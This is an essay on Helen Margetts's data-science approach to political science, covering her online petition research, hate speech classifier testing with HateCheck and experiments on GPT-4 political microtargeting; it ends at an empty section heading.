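# Helen Margetts on data science and the study of politics

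## Margetts's case for a data science of politics

Helen Margetts is a British political scientist who studies how digital technology affects government and political behaviour. For more than a decade she has argued that her discipline should adopt the methods of data science, which uses computers to collect and analyse very large sets of records. People now conduct a good part of their political lives online, leaving records of a kind political scientists never had before. Computer scientists know how to handle these records, but few are trained to interpret them politically. Margetts therefore wants social scientists to learn the methods and warns against leaving the field to computer scientists.

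Margetts has worked in both computing and political science. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Helen Margetts*, she took a degree in mathematics at Bristol and worked as a programmer and systems analyst at Rank Xerox before going to the London School of Economics (LSE) in 1989 to study politics. She completed a doctorate in government there in 1996, became a professor at University College London, and in 2004 joined the Oxford Internet Institute, a University of Oxford department that does social science research on the internet. She directed it from October 2011 to April 2018. When Pearson, in *The Risk of Inequity is Always There, Wherever You've Got AI*, asked how her interest in the subject began, Margetts recalled that nobody mentioned computers in her master's course on public administration. She assumed that government had large computer systems and wanted to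 find out where they were.

### From surveys to digital traces

Margetts gave a lecture called "The Data Science of Politics" at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science, in March 2016, and published an article with the same title in *Political Studies Review* the following year. In *Turing Lecture*, Margetts (2016) starts from a shortage of data. Political science grew out of history and for a long time consisted mostly of detailed descriptions of institutions. After the Second World War it turned to political behaviour and relied on opinion surveys, because election results, the other large source of data, were difficult to link to anything else. The internet and social media then changed both politics and the supply of data. They brought new forms of mobilisation, which in her view make both democratic and authoritarian regimes less stable and less predictable,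 a condition she and three co-authors call "political turbulence". People who organise through social media also generate data, which data science might use to understand, explain and "even predict" the turbulence.

When she said this, it was still unclear how much social media contributed to the turbulence. Two months later she gave the closing address at a web science conference, and Bruns (2016), in *Social Media and Collective Political Action*, noted her view that people strongly felt such collective action was happening, but that evidence about how and why was still scarce.

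Digital trace data are the records people leave behind when they use digital services, such as signatures, clicks, posts or journeys. Margetts (2013) gave an example from her own research, a dataset of hourly signing rates for 30,000 petitions in the UK and the US over three years. Until then, she wrote, political scientists had data on this scale only for voting, and only at election time. Traces can also reveal what people would hide from an interviewer. *The Challenge of Big Data and Data Science* (Brady 2019), a review of the field by a Berkeley political scientist, describes how Seth Stephens-Davidowitz used the share of Google searches containing a racial slur in each American media market to estimate that racial animus lost Barack Obama roughly 4% of the national popular vote in 2008.

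Margetts also argues that people report their own online behaviour very inaccurately in surveys, compared with the records of what they did. Survey researchers are reluctant to drop long-running questions, so questionnaires grow longer and fit digital behaviour less and less well. Self-reports are a problem offline too. In a study that Brady discusses, Stephen Ansolabehere and Eitan Hersh matched respondents to a 2008 election survey with official voter records from all fifty states. Socioeconomic characteristics had a weaker connection with voting in the official records than in people's own accounts. Misreporting therefore inflates turnout and also makes voting look more closely tied to social position than it is.

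Trace data also have gaps, some of which surveys can fill. Official records often lack a person's education or income, which surveys routinely collect. They also omit people who could have acted but didn't. Campaign finance records, in Brady's example, identify donors but not potential donors. Internet users are younger than the population as a whole. Platform companies also work constantly to make people participate more, so a researcher may mistake the effect of a company's design for a political preference. Margetts stresses this last problem and holds that it takes social science to separate ordinary human behaviour from behaviour that an algorithm has induced. Surveys remain useful, and the study of misreported voting needed both a survey and official records.

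The wider field, computational social science, combines computational methods, usually applied to large datasets, with social science theory to study human behaviour. A study of Chinese censorship by Gary King and colleagues shows what the theory contributes. They collected blog posts before the censors reached them, which usually happened within a day, and used automated text analysis to compare the posts that disappeared with those that survived. Their question, whether the censors wanted to suppress criticism or to prevent people from acting together, came from political science. Posts that harshly criticised leaders and policies were no more likely to disappear than other posts. The censors targeted posts that might encourage collective action, whatever their content.

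### Experiments and machine learning

Traces show what people did but usually not why they did it. Online experiments can investigate the cause by randomly assigning internet users to different conditions and comparing what they do. Robert Bond and colleagues ran one on Facebook on the day of the 2010 US midterm elections. About 60 million users saw an encouragement to vote, information about their polling place and the faces of up to six friends who had already reported voting. A second group of over 600,000 saw the same message without the faces, and a control group saw nothing. Users who saw the faces were two percentage points more likely to say that they had voted than users who saw the message alone. Because users were assigned at random, the faces must account for the difference. However, this result again relies on people's own reports of whether they voted.

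The faces are an example of social information, which shows people what others have done. Margetts regards it as the main thing social media have added to political life, because people have always associated with the like-minded but never before saw so much of what others were doing. She wrote in *Political behaviour and the acoustics of social media* (2017) that "we need data and experiments" to learn how social information shapes politics. The Oxford Internet Institute's *A 'stranglehold' on the data that could help explain political extremism* (2017) records that she pressed Facebook that year to open its data to researchers.

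In a natural experiment, something outside the researcher's control splits people into groups almost as if by chance. This happened in Los Angeles in 2003, when officials cut the number of voting precincts by two-thirds for a statewide recall election. Many voters had to use a new polling place, while others kept their old one. Brady and John McNulty mapped the addresses of millions of registered voters and found that a change of polling place on its own lowered turnout by a few percentage points, and that greater distance lowered it further.

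Machine learning, software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer, can also sort and measure more material than any research team could read. Justin Grimmer and colleagues studied how members of the US House of Representatives win credit for public money spent in their districts. They coded a set of press releases by hand and used these to train a program, which then sorted all 170,000 releases issued between 2005 and 2010 into five categories. They found that constituents responded more to how many messages they received than to how much money the messages mentioned.

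Margetts told Pearson in 2025 that machine learning differs from older software in being "more inductive than deductive". If a benefits office uses rule-based software to catch fraud, for example, officials write down the rule ("if this, then do that") and the program applies it to each claim, as a clerk would. With machine learning, the office supplies past claims that investigators have already found to be honest or fraudulent, and the software infers from these cases which features tend to go with fraud. Anyone can inspect a written rule, but a data-driven system, she said, is "like a black box". The phrase "algorithmic governance" irritates her because a bureaucracy, being a set of rules, is already an algorithm, and a government becomes less algorithmic when it adopts machine learning.

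Trained models differ from the older software in how they acquire their patterns. Once trained, a model usually applies a fixed formula to every new case, much as the older software did. The pattern depends on researchers' judgment as well as the data. In the study of press releases, the researchers chose the categories and decided which releases belonged in each, and a different definition of claiming credit would have produced a different classifier. This supports Margetts's view that the technique needs people who can define political concepts.

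The computational toolkit also includes agent-based models, simulations in which many software agents follow rules and interact. Researchers use them to see how the whole system behaves as a result. The best-known early example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, which showed how individual choices can interact to produce segregation.

### Five recommendations to social scientists

Margetts had set out what she wanted from her colleagues some years before the lecture. Margetts (2013) made five recommendations, which also appeared on the LSE Impact blog:

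1. Social scientists should accept that research teams will mix disciplines, including mathematics, physics and engineering. Her own petitions team consisted of a computer scientist, a physicist and herself.
2. They should bring political theorists and philosophers into those teams, so that ethics forms part of a project from the start. The British government had just committed £65 million to research on big data.
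3. They should teach coding and data analysis with a social science focus. Of 20 American master's courses in big data analytics on one list, nearly all came from computer science or informatics departments.
4. They should meet policymakers to discuss the problems that big data pose for government in particular. Federal officials in Washington received a stream of invitations to events on the subject, but few of these dealt with the concerns of public agencies.
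5. They should develop theory that takes in what the new data show. At a conference session on big data, one of the few policymakers present had asked the panel, "where is the theory?"

The third recommendation resonated with the sociologist Mark Carrigan. In *Five Recommendations for Social Scientists in responding to big data*, Carrigan (2014) called his methods training "hugely limited". He was teaching himself to code with an online course, but did not think this would work for social science as a whole. He feared that successive cohorts of data scientists would train in isolation from the concerns of social science.

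The discipline at least took up coding. By 2019 Brady found that political science departments at major universities were already teaching programming in R or Python, along with methods of prediction and causal inference. He thought learning the architecture of very large data systems would be a waste of time for most political scientists. But he agreed with Margetts that the work needs teams, because in his view one person can no longer learn enough about data, software and statistics to stand at the forefront of the discipline, as was possible when he trained.

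### Can prediction replace explanation?

The policymaker's question about theory leads to the main dispute over method. Social scientists have traditionally wanted to explain. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) describes them as starting from a causal theory and using statistical models almost exclusively to test it. Computer scientists more often want to predict, and they judge a model by how well it does on cases it has not seen. A model can predict well without explaining. For example, places with more police often have more crime, so the number of officers may help to predict the crime rate, but this does not show that police cause crime or that a city could reduce crime by dismissing them.

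Brady gives three reasons why some data science enthusiasts neglect causes. Some believe that enough data will settle the matter. He calls this simply false, because a large dataset may still contain the wrong cases or omit the actual cause. Others expect machine learning to uncover hidden insights, but it may only be fitting complicated curves. He has more respect for those who think causal inference is so difficult that researchers do better to concentrate on prediction.

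Jon Kleinberg and colleagues stated that position carefully in 2015, arguing that some important policy problems need only a prediction. One of their examples is hip and knee surgery. Rehabilitation takes a long time, so the operation makes sense only for patients who will live long enough to complete it. A health system can choose those patients by accurately predicting who will survive, without a theory of why the others die.

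The economist Susan Athey replied in 2017 that many such problems, including ones in health care and criminal justice, require some causal inference before a prediction is useful. She applied the point to inspections, which are often cited to show the value of prediction. A model can rank buildings or restaurants by how likely they are to have something wrong with them. But an agency sends inspectors to change what owners do, and the riskiest premises may not be those where a visit makes the most difference. Similarly, a score that predicts who will vote does not identify the people whom a campaign's phone call would persuade to vote. Predictions can also change the behaviour they rely on. Athey notes that if people learn that shopping at certain stores improves their credit score, they may start shopping there, which makes the score less reliable.

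Kleinberg claims only that *some* problems need no more than prediction, so the two positions are compatible. The cases differ in how much the decision-maker already knows about the effect of acting. Doctors know what a new hip does for a patient who recovers, so they need only predict who will recover. An inspectorate often does not know what its visits achieve, and it cannot learn this from a better ranking of risks.

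Kleinberg and Athey were in fact both among Margetts's co-authors on a paper in *Nature* in 2021, led by Jake Hofman of Microsoft Research, that tried to bring the two aims together. Hofman had prepared the ground with two colleagues. Hofman (2017), in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, had argued that researchers should treat predictive accuracy and interpretability as complements, and should work out how far anyone can predict complex social systems at all. The 2021 paper, which the Computational Social Science Lab's *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* summarises, sorts research into four kinds according to whether it seeks causes and whether it predicts outcomes. Questions about voter turnout can illustrate them:

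| Kind of research | Seeks causes? | Predicts outcomes? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive modelling | No | No | Which groups voted least at the last election? |
| Explanatory modelling | Yes | No | Does moving a polling place lower turnout? |
| Predictive modelling | No | Yes | Which registered voters will stay at home next time? |
| Integrative modelling | Yes | Yes | If another city moves its polling places, how far will turnout fall there? |

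Integrative modelling seeks causal explanations and tests them by how well they predict new cases. This is a harder test than either aim alone, because an explanation can fit the election that suggested it and fail at the next one, and a forecast that relies on correlations can fail when the rules change. Hofman and his co-authors acknowledge that such work is rare. To encourage it, they recommend testing models outside the setting where they were developed, labelling each study by its type of research, registering predictive analyses in advance, and setting common tasks for comparing rival explanations.

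Other political scientists had been moving in a similar direction, some more cautiously than others. In *Considerations for Machine Learning Use in Political Research*, Moses and Box-Steffensmeier expect machine learning to refine measurement and handle nonlinear relationships, but think the discipline still needs a clear understanding of the method's pitfalls. Brady concludes that data science has so far given political scientists mainly automated pattern recognition and better prediction. He urges them to combine prediction with causal evidence from experiments, and sees "much more work" ahead before anyone can confidently project a model into the future.

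*Don't "research fast and break things"* (2022), a work on the ethics of computational social science, raises a more fundamental objection. Hofman and his co-authors count the estimate of a causal effect as explanation even when nobody can say what mechanism produces it. The 2022 work argues that this is too permissive, and that the parts of a model should be understandable and correspond to known processes. An experiment can establish an effect without revealing its mechanism, as the Facebook experiment with faces did. The objection has more force when someone wants to apply the result elsewhere. In Los Angeles, moving polling places reduced turnout because voters had to find the new place and some had to travel further to reach it. A city that moves its polling places only a short distance should expect just the first effect, so a single overall estimate from Los Angeles would mislead it.

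## Online petitions: what trace data and experiments showed

Margetts's research on online petitions, which combines trace data with experiments, is the fullest example of the approach she recommends. She carried it out with the political scientist Peter John, the computer scientist Scott Hale and the physicist Taha Yasseri. *Political Turbulence* (Margetts, John and colleagues, 2015), the book that brought this work together, starts from "tiny acts" of participation, such as sharing a post or signing a petition. These acts take almost no effort but can set off chain reactions that grow into a campaign.

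Petition sites are useful for studying this because they record failures as well as successes, whereas paper petitions that never reached Parliament usually left no record. Some online petitions have also had an effect. One against road pricing collected 1.8 million signatures on the British government's site in 2007, and policymakers admitted off the record that it helped to end the policy.

### Most petitions fail, and the rest succeed quickly

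The government's first petition site, run by No. 10 Downing Street, promised an official response to any petition with 500 signatures. For *Petition Growth and Success Rates* (2013), Hale, Margetts and Yasseri used a program that recorded every petition's signature total once a day from February 2009 until the site closed in March 2011. Only 534 of the 8,326 petitions (6%) reached 500 signatures. Of those, 230 did so on the day they were launched, and the median time was two days.

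Daily counts can't show what happens within the first day, so when the government opened a new site in August 2011, the team collected the totals every hour. *Rapid rise and decay in petition signing* (Yasseri, Hale and Margetts, 2017) analysed nearly 20,000 petitions from the site's first 18 months, along with 1,800 from the White House's equivalent. Half of the British petitions had just one signature. About 0.7% reached the 10,000 needed for an official response, and 0.1% reached the 100,000 needed for a parliamentary debate. An earlier draft, *Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions* (Yasseri, Hale and Margetts, 2013), reports that petitions with 100,000 signatures after three months had collected an average of 3,000 within the first ten hours.

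To describe this pattern, they adapted a model of how attention to news stories fades:

N(t + 1) = N(t) × (1 + μ × r(t))

N(t) is the number of signatures a petition has after t hours. The growth rate μ belongs to the individual petition and is higher for one with more appeal. The "outreach factor" r(t) is the same for every petition on the site and shrinks as a petition gets older. In each hour, then, existing signatures bring in new ones, but fewer and fewer of them. With invented figures, two petitions that both start with 100 signatures would grow like this:

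| Hour | Outreach factor r | Petition A (μ = 0.5) | Petition B (μ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 150 | 200 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 180 | 280 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 189 | 308 |

Petition B gains almost all of its lead in the first two hours, and then both petitions slow down together. The outreach factor fell to 0.1% within ten hours on the British site and within thirty on the American site. At that level, a petition like A with 10,000 signatures would gain only five in the next hour. Yasseri and his co-authors conclude that a petition's fate is "virtually set" after a day or two.

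This was a surprise, because standard theories of collective action predict an S-shaped curve. In the threshold models of Thomas Schelling and Mark Granovetter, each person joins once enough others have. A few people join without waiting for anyone, most wait for a fair number, and some wait until nearly everyone has joined. Support should therefore grow slowly, then quickly, then level off. The successful petitions had no slow start, even in the hourly data, and the team's model fitted the growth better than two S-shaped curves did. The idea of thresholds could still be right. Signing takes so little effort that many people may be willing to do it without waiting for others, in which case a petitioner's main difficulty is reaching them while the petition is new.

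The model describes the slowdown but does not explain it. The outreach factor could fall because people lose interest, because the petition has already reached most of those who would sign, or because they have stopped passing it on. Hourly totals also do not show whether signers heard about a petition from a friend or a celebrity. Chan, Lai and colleagues (2017), who used signature times from the White House site, point out that researchers often cannot observe how a petition spread from person to person.

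### Does it matter how many have already signed?

An early burst of signatures might attract more, because later visitors see a large number and decide to join. The growth curves fit this explanation, but they would look much the same if early supporters had more friends to tell. Margetts, John and colleagues tested the explanation with a randomised online experiment, reported in *Social information and political participation on the internet* (2011). The 668 participants used their own internet connections and considered six petitions on international issues, such as whaling and climate change. A control group of 173 saw the petitions without signature counts. The other 495 also saw how many people had signed: fewer than 100 for two of the petitions, between 100 and a million for another two, and more than a million for the last two. The researchers took all the numbers from real petitions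 on the same issues, so they did not deceive participants.

| Number of earlier signers shown | Share willing to sign | Difference from control group |
|---|---|---|
| None shown (control) | 61.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 60.6% | −0.9 points |
| 100 to 1 million | 63.4% | +1.9 points |
| More than 1 million | 66.7% | +5.2 points |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. Social information therefore made people somewhat more willing to sign. Participants could also give 20p of their fee to each cause, but the numbers had no significant effect on whether they did.

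Margetts and colleagues suggest that a million signatures may be a tipping point, but their experiment supports this only weakly. The middle category was very broad, with numbers from 1,189 to 575,000, so the effect could begin well below a million. They also compared each category only with the control group and not with the other categories, so it is unclear whether a million signatures work better than half a million. Hardly any petition reaches a million, and an effect that appears at that point cannot explain why one petition takes off in its first ten hours and another doesn't.

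To find part of the answer, the team studied the people who join first. For *Leadership without Leaders?* (2013), Margetts, John and colleagues ran a laboratory game with 186 participants, who played anonymously in groups of seven to ten. In each round, every player received ten tokens and read about a local cause. If the group gave at least 60% of its tokens, everyone received an extra payment, including those who had given nothing. A selfish player would keep the tokens and hope that others reached the target. In the rounds used for this study, players could see how many others had already contributed.

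Just under half of the players never went first. Those who tended to go early or late did so fairly consistently, as threshold models assume. Questionnaires after the game showed that extraverts and people who believed they controlled their own fate tended to contribute early, while agreeable people tended to wait. Agreeableness had a stronger association with timing than extraversion did. One additional unit on the trait scale was associated with contributing about 3.1 places later for agreeableness, compared with 1.8 places earlier for extraversion. How much people valued cooperation was unrelated to when they contributed.

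The paper argues from this that online campaigns can do without traditional leaders if they have enough "starters". The results for whole groups fit that argument less well. If one or two starters were decisive, a group with a very extraverted member should have done better, but the average and lowest extraversion scores in a group predicted success and the highest did not. Reluctant members seem to have held groups back, which makes sense when the target requires most of the tokens in a small group. A petition draws on millions of people, so reluctant people can ignore it without harming it.

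### What happened when the site showed trending petitions

In March 2012 the Cabinet Office, which ran the new site, added a list to its homepage of the six petitions that had gained the most signatures in the past hour. The team was already collecting hourly totals, so it could treat the change as a natural experiment. *How digital design shapes political participation* (Hale, John and colleagues, 2018) compared signing before and after the change. Visitors did not choose when the list appeared, so those who came just before and just after should have been similar apart from what they saw, which supports a causal interpretation.

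The list did not produce more signatures overall. A line fitted to data from the first half of 2012 gives 11,846 signatures a day before the change and 7,308 a day after it. The fall cannot all be attributed to the list, because the site was losing its novelty and the estimates depended on which dates the team included, but no choice of dates produced a rise. *Investigating Political Participation and Social Information Using Big Data* (Hale, John and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the study, covered 22 months and found no significant change in the total.

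Signatures did become more concentrated on popular petitions. The team measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every petition receives the same number of signatures and approaches 1 if a single petition receives nearly all of them. The coefficient rose from an average of 0.85 in the three months before the change to 0.92 in the three months after.

The researchers also compared petitions in neighbouring places on the list. A petition in first place is already popular, so they subtracted each petition's average over the previous 18 hours. After this adjustment, the first petition gained between 3.8 and 11.3 more signatures an hour than the second. Third place had a small advantage over fourth, but second had none over third. The list had two columns, and Hale and colleagues suspect that visitors read down the left-hand one, which held the first and third petitions. The adjustment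 is imperfect because a petition that has just reached the top may be speeding up for other reasons, but that would not easily explain why the advantage followed the page layout.

The size of the overall effect is less certain. Traffic records from a later period suggest that about 40% of active visits passed through the homepage. If all those visitors had signed one of the top few petitions, the Gini coefficient should have risen by about 0.06, but it rose by 0.07. The team considers the two figures consistent and infers that almost everyone who saw the list responded to it. But a rise above the supposed maximum may also mean that something else was concentrating signatures. For example, old petitions that few people were signing were accumulating on the site.

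The traffic records also revealed a group the team calls "aimless petitioners", who searched for the site or typed in its address, apparently wanting to sign something without having decided what. Officials had expected the list to attract more signers without affecting what they signed. Instead, it changed what people signed but did not attract more signers. Officials could have found this out by first showing the list to a random half of visitors, as private companies routinely do with website changes, but they did not.

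### How turbulent is online politics?

*Political Turbulence* concludes that social media make politics "unstable, unpredictable, and often unsustainable", as Michael Baurmann put it in his speech in *Digitalisierung und Demokratie*, edited by Landwehr. The petition studies best support "unstable". Signatures arrive in bursts, and most petitions attract few signatures while a small number attract very many. The pattern continued on a later version of the site. *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government* (Vidgen and Yasseri 2019) found that ten of the 10,950 petitions from 2015 to 2017 collected 30% of all signatures. The largest, which called for a second referendum on leaving the European Union, had 4.15 million.

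Very unequal outcomes can still be predictable. City populations are very unequal, yet nobody doubts that London will be Britain's largest city next year. A petition's prospects are fairly clear once it is a day old, but there is less information to predict them before its launch. Vidgen and Yasseri sorted petitions into ten issues and found that the chance of reaching 10,000 signatures ranged only from 3.1% to 5.6% across issues. However, a petition's topic is a crude guide, and a forecaster who knew which campaign groups planned to email their members about it might do much better.

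Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts had tested unpredictability more directly with music. They divided listeners into separate groups that each saw only their own download counts, and different songs became hits in different groups. The petition site has only one history, so nobody can rerun 2012 to see whether other petitions would have succeeded, although the trending list shows that a small design change could redirect support.

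The petition data are least useful for judging whether online campaigns last, because the record stops when people stop signing. In a review of the book, Ivor Gaber, a professor of journalism, wrote that Jeremy Corbyn's campaign for the Labour leadership involved plenty of online "slacktivism", but that full halls, paid affiliation fees and votes produced the upheaval. He argued that social media made change more likely without causing it. Petitions have also lost some importance since the team collected its data. Dave Karpf, who studies digital activism, notes that the White House petition site went offline during the Trump years and that movements came to prefer other tactics.

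### Who signs, and what a signature means

The team often describes its data as covering an "entire population", unlike a survey sample. This is true of the petitions on a site and their signatures, but not of citizens. Vidgen and Yasseri cite a Hansard Society figure that only 28% of the public had created or signed an online petition. People who signed several petitions are also counted more than once, and the No. 10 site took more than 8 million signatures from about 5 million email addresses. A site's record also omits some of what people wanted to say, since the government's site accepted only about a third of the petitions submitted between 2015 and 2017.

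The records may contain errors. Newswise reported a Boise State University study that found delays and discrepancies in the signature counts on the White House site. Such problems matter for research in which the first few hours are decisive.

Hale and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that trace data don't come "with handy demographics attached". They could not tell how old signers were, what they earned, or what they did before and after visiting the site. The experiments supply some of the missing information, but about different people. The personality findings come from 186 players in a laboratory, and nobody knows how extraverted the signers of a real petition were. Linking the two kinds of evidence would require surveying actual signers, with their consent.

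One kind of trace can also be a poor proxy for another. *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of more than a million social media posts that linked to Change.org petitions. Posts expressing moral outrage were more likely to go viral but were not associated with more signatures. A researcher who had only the posts would have overestimated how much support outrage brings.

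### Who controls the data

Margetts and her colleagues could do this research because the government's site displayed its totals publicly. Margetts, Hale and colleagues (2018) also made their own dataset public. But about half of the visits to the site came from Facebook and Twitter, where the researchers could not follow what happened. The growth model therefore leaves out how people passed petitions on through those platforms.

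According to the 2018 study of trending petitions, closed platforms leave researchers without data, and Twitter received a disproportionate share of scholarly attention simply because its data were easy to obtain. Twitter ended free access in 2023. Researchers can sometimes work with a company instead. Bond, Fariss and colleagues were able to run the voting experiment in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012) because Facebook took part, and two of them worked there. Such arrangements let the company decide which questions researchers may ask.

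*Computational social science: Obstacles and opportunities*, a 2020 *Science* paper that Margetts co-wrote with a group led by David Lazer, proposed remedies. It called for enforceable guidelines for collaboration between companies and academics, covering ethics, transparency, researchers' independence and the ability of others to repeat the work. It also called for shared research infrastructure that protects privacy, including large panels of volunteers for experiments. Volunteers could also answer questions about themselves, which would help fill in the missing demographics. The paper argued that universities would have to change too, because their departments and incentives do little to encourage research across disciplines.

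The European Union has since made some data access a legal requirement. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to let qualifying researchers use data that are already publicly accessible. Researchers who want non-public data apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. If the regulator approves, it requests the data from the company, which can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets. This procedure became available on 29 October 2025. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, but these include effects on elections and civic debate, so a study of how platforms steer political attention could qualify.

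Companies have not always complied. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain public data. That December it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access.

British law is weaker. The Data (Use and Access) Act, passed in June 2025, lets ministers make regulations requiring online services to give information to independent researchers, but does not itself give researchers access to any data. The power covers only research into online safety, which would probably include a study of hate speech more easily than one of why people sign petitions.

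## Machine learning as tool and subject: hate speech and political persuasion

Margetts's team could take its numbers directly from the petition site, but most political material online is text. A researcher who wants to know how much hatred politicians receive, for example, must first decide which of millions of posts are hateful. Machine learning can do this sorting, and at the Alan Turing Institute Margetts worked on ways of checking how well it works. More recently she has studied how the technology itself affects politics, in experiments on whether large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change people's political opinions.

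### How software learns to recognise hate

Researchers have usually built hate speech classifiers the way Justin Grimmer and colleagues sorted press releases, by training a program on examples that people had labelled. The program therefore learns the annotators' view of what counts as hate. Researchers then test it on labelled posts they held back from training.

Somebody therefore has to define hate before training starts. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), which Margetts co-wrote, defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people because they belong to one. Protected groups are those defined by race, religion, sex, disability and other characteristics, following laws such as Britain's Equality Act. Under this definition, "Death to all capitalists" is not hate speech. Someone studying threats against politicians would need a broader definition, because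 a classifier trained on this one would miss many of the relevant posts.

Testing on held-back posts can also make a classifier look better than it is, because those posts come from the same collection as the training posts and share its peculiarities. If most of the collected posts that mention Muslims are hateful, a program can score well on the held-back posts by flagging every mention of Muslims.

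HateCheck consists of short sentences written to expose such tricks. To decide what to test, the team reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flag people who quote abuse in order to condemn it. Of the final 29 tests, 18 contain different kinds of hateful sentence and 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones. Most sentences have a slot for the name of a group, so the team could test a classifier on the same words about women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators checked every sentence. The team discarded those on which the annotators disagreed too much, along with others from the same templates, leaving 3,728 sentences.

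One test uses negation. "No Muslim deserves to die" names a group and mentions death but is plainly not hateful, and a classifier passes only if it labels the sentence non-hateful. Röttger and his co-authors ran all the tests on four classifiers in late 2020 and early 2021. Two were versions of BERT, a Google language model, which the team had trained on different sets of labelled tweets. The other two were commercial products, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw unit and SiftNinja from the company Two Hat.

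| Share classified correctly | BERT (25,000 tweets) | BERT (100,000 tweets) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful sentences | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| All harmless sentences | 36.0% | 48.5% | 48.2% | 86.6% |
| Negated hate | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Slurs reclaimed by their targets | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |

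SiftNinja did well on negation only because it labelled nearly everything harmless. The other three seem to have relied heavily on keywords. Such errors affect research as well as moderation. If the amount of abuse stayed the same but more people quoted and condemned it, a researcher using Perspective to measure hate would have reported a rise. The first version of BERT also classified only 35% of the template sentences about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for the other six groups, so it could have badly distorted a comparison between the groups.

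A good result on HateCheck shows only that a classifier lacks a particular weakness. HateCheck's sentences average nine words, come without context and are all in English. The team also left out humour, because the people it interviewed did not agree on when a joke is hateful.

### Have newer models solved the problem?

Researchers can now give a language model a definition of hate and a post to judge, without labelled examples. This makes the definition explicit, but the model may not apply it well. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested various definitions on three openly available models, Llama-3, Mistral and Flan-T5. On average, the models misjudged between 77% and 94% of the HateCheck sentences that quote hate in order to condemn it. None of the three is a leading model today, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the best current models perform.

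According to *xList-Hate* (2026), language models often disagree markedly about the same post, so a researcher who switches models may also change the definition of hate speech without noticing. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) ran all of HateCheck on four recent models from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, and found that the models did not measure the same thing for every target group. Comparisons between groups therefore remain risky, as they were with BERT. Other teams have written versions of HateCheck for ten languages (*Multilingual HateCheck*, 2022) and for Southeast Asian languages (*SEAHateCheck*, 2026).

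Ordinary posts pose a different problem because hate is rare among them. Suppose 100 posts in 10,000 are hateful, and a classifier catches 90 of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 585 posts, of which 495 are not hateful, and a researcher who used that total to measure hate would overstate it almost sixfold. *HateDay* (2024), which assembled a representative sample of one day on Twitter, found that testing on standard academic datasets greatly overestimates how well detectors perform in practice. It advised against using public models for automated moderation.

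The text that classifiers have to judge also keeps changing. *HateBench* (2025) tested detectors on text written by language models. Perspective correctly classified 82% of the harmless text from GPT-3.5 but only 46% of that from its successor, GPT-4, partly because GPT-4 swore far more often. Yet Perspective had recognised 98% of the harmless swearing in HateCheck, which illustrates the warning about reading too much into a good result. The safest check is for researchers to label a random sample of the posts they are studying and compare their labels with the classifier's.

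### Do tailored messages persuade better?

Language models can also write political messages and make it easy to tailor them to each voter. Fears about this practice, called microtargeting, date from the 2016 US presidential election, when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica used data from some 50 million Facebook users to target advertisements. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Kobi Hackenburg, then a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Margetts tested whether tailoring by GPT-4 makes messages more persuasive.

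The 8,587 American participants first answered questions about themselves, including their age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote most of them an argument of about 200 words on one of four issues, such as support for NATO. A random 64% received a message tailored to one to nine of their real attributes, while 10% received one tailored to false attributes. Another 16% received a generic message, and a control group of 10% read nothing.

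| Message | Average gain in agreement over the control group |
|---|---|
| Generic | 6.20 points |
| Tailored to real attributes | 4.83 points |
| Tailored to false attributes | 3.12 points |

The points are percentage points on a scale of agreement, so a gain of five does not mean five people in a hundred changed sides. The generic and correctly tailored messages did not differ significantly, and using nine attributes worked no better than using one. Margetts told the University of Oxford (2024) that the result challenged technology leaders' "grand claims" about microtargeting.

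The experiment does not rule out a benefit from knowing the reader. The comparison between messages tailored to real attributes and those tailored to false ones best isolates the value of correct information, because GPT-4 had the same instructions for both. Correct information added 1.7 points, which was not statistically significant overall, though on NATO the gap was a significant 4.7 points. Tailoring may have had a small benefit that something else about the tailored messages cancelled out. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have lacked accurate information about what particular groups think, or may have written to a stereotype of them.

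The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that the study used simple demographic facts rather than richer psychological traits. Other researchers have found an advantage for advertisements matched to personality. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) reported four studies of such advertisements in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, and Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* that pop-up warnings did not remove the benefit. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that tailoring might work under other conditions, but pointed out that campaigns hold data on age and party, and rarely on personality. They also noted that their experiment measured changes in attitude directly, unlike several of the studies cited against them. This matters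 because people can like a message more without being persuaded by it, as *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out.

An independent team came to a similar conclusion about tailoring. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Later experiments with far more participants contradicted the finding about interaction.

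### Larger models and longer conversations

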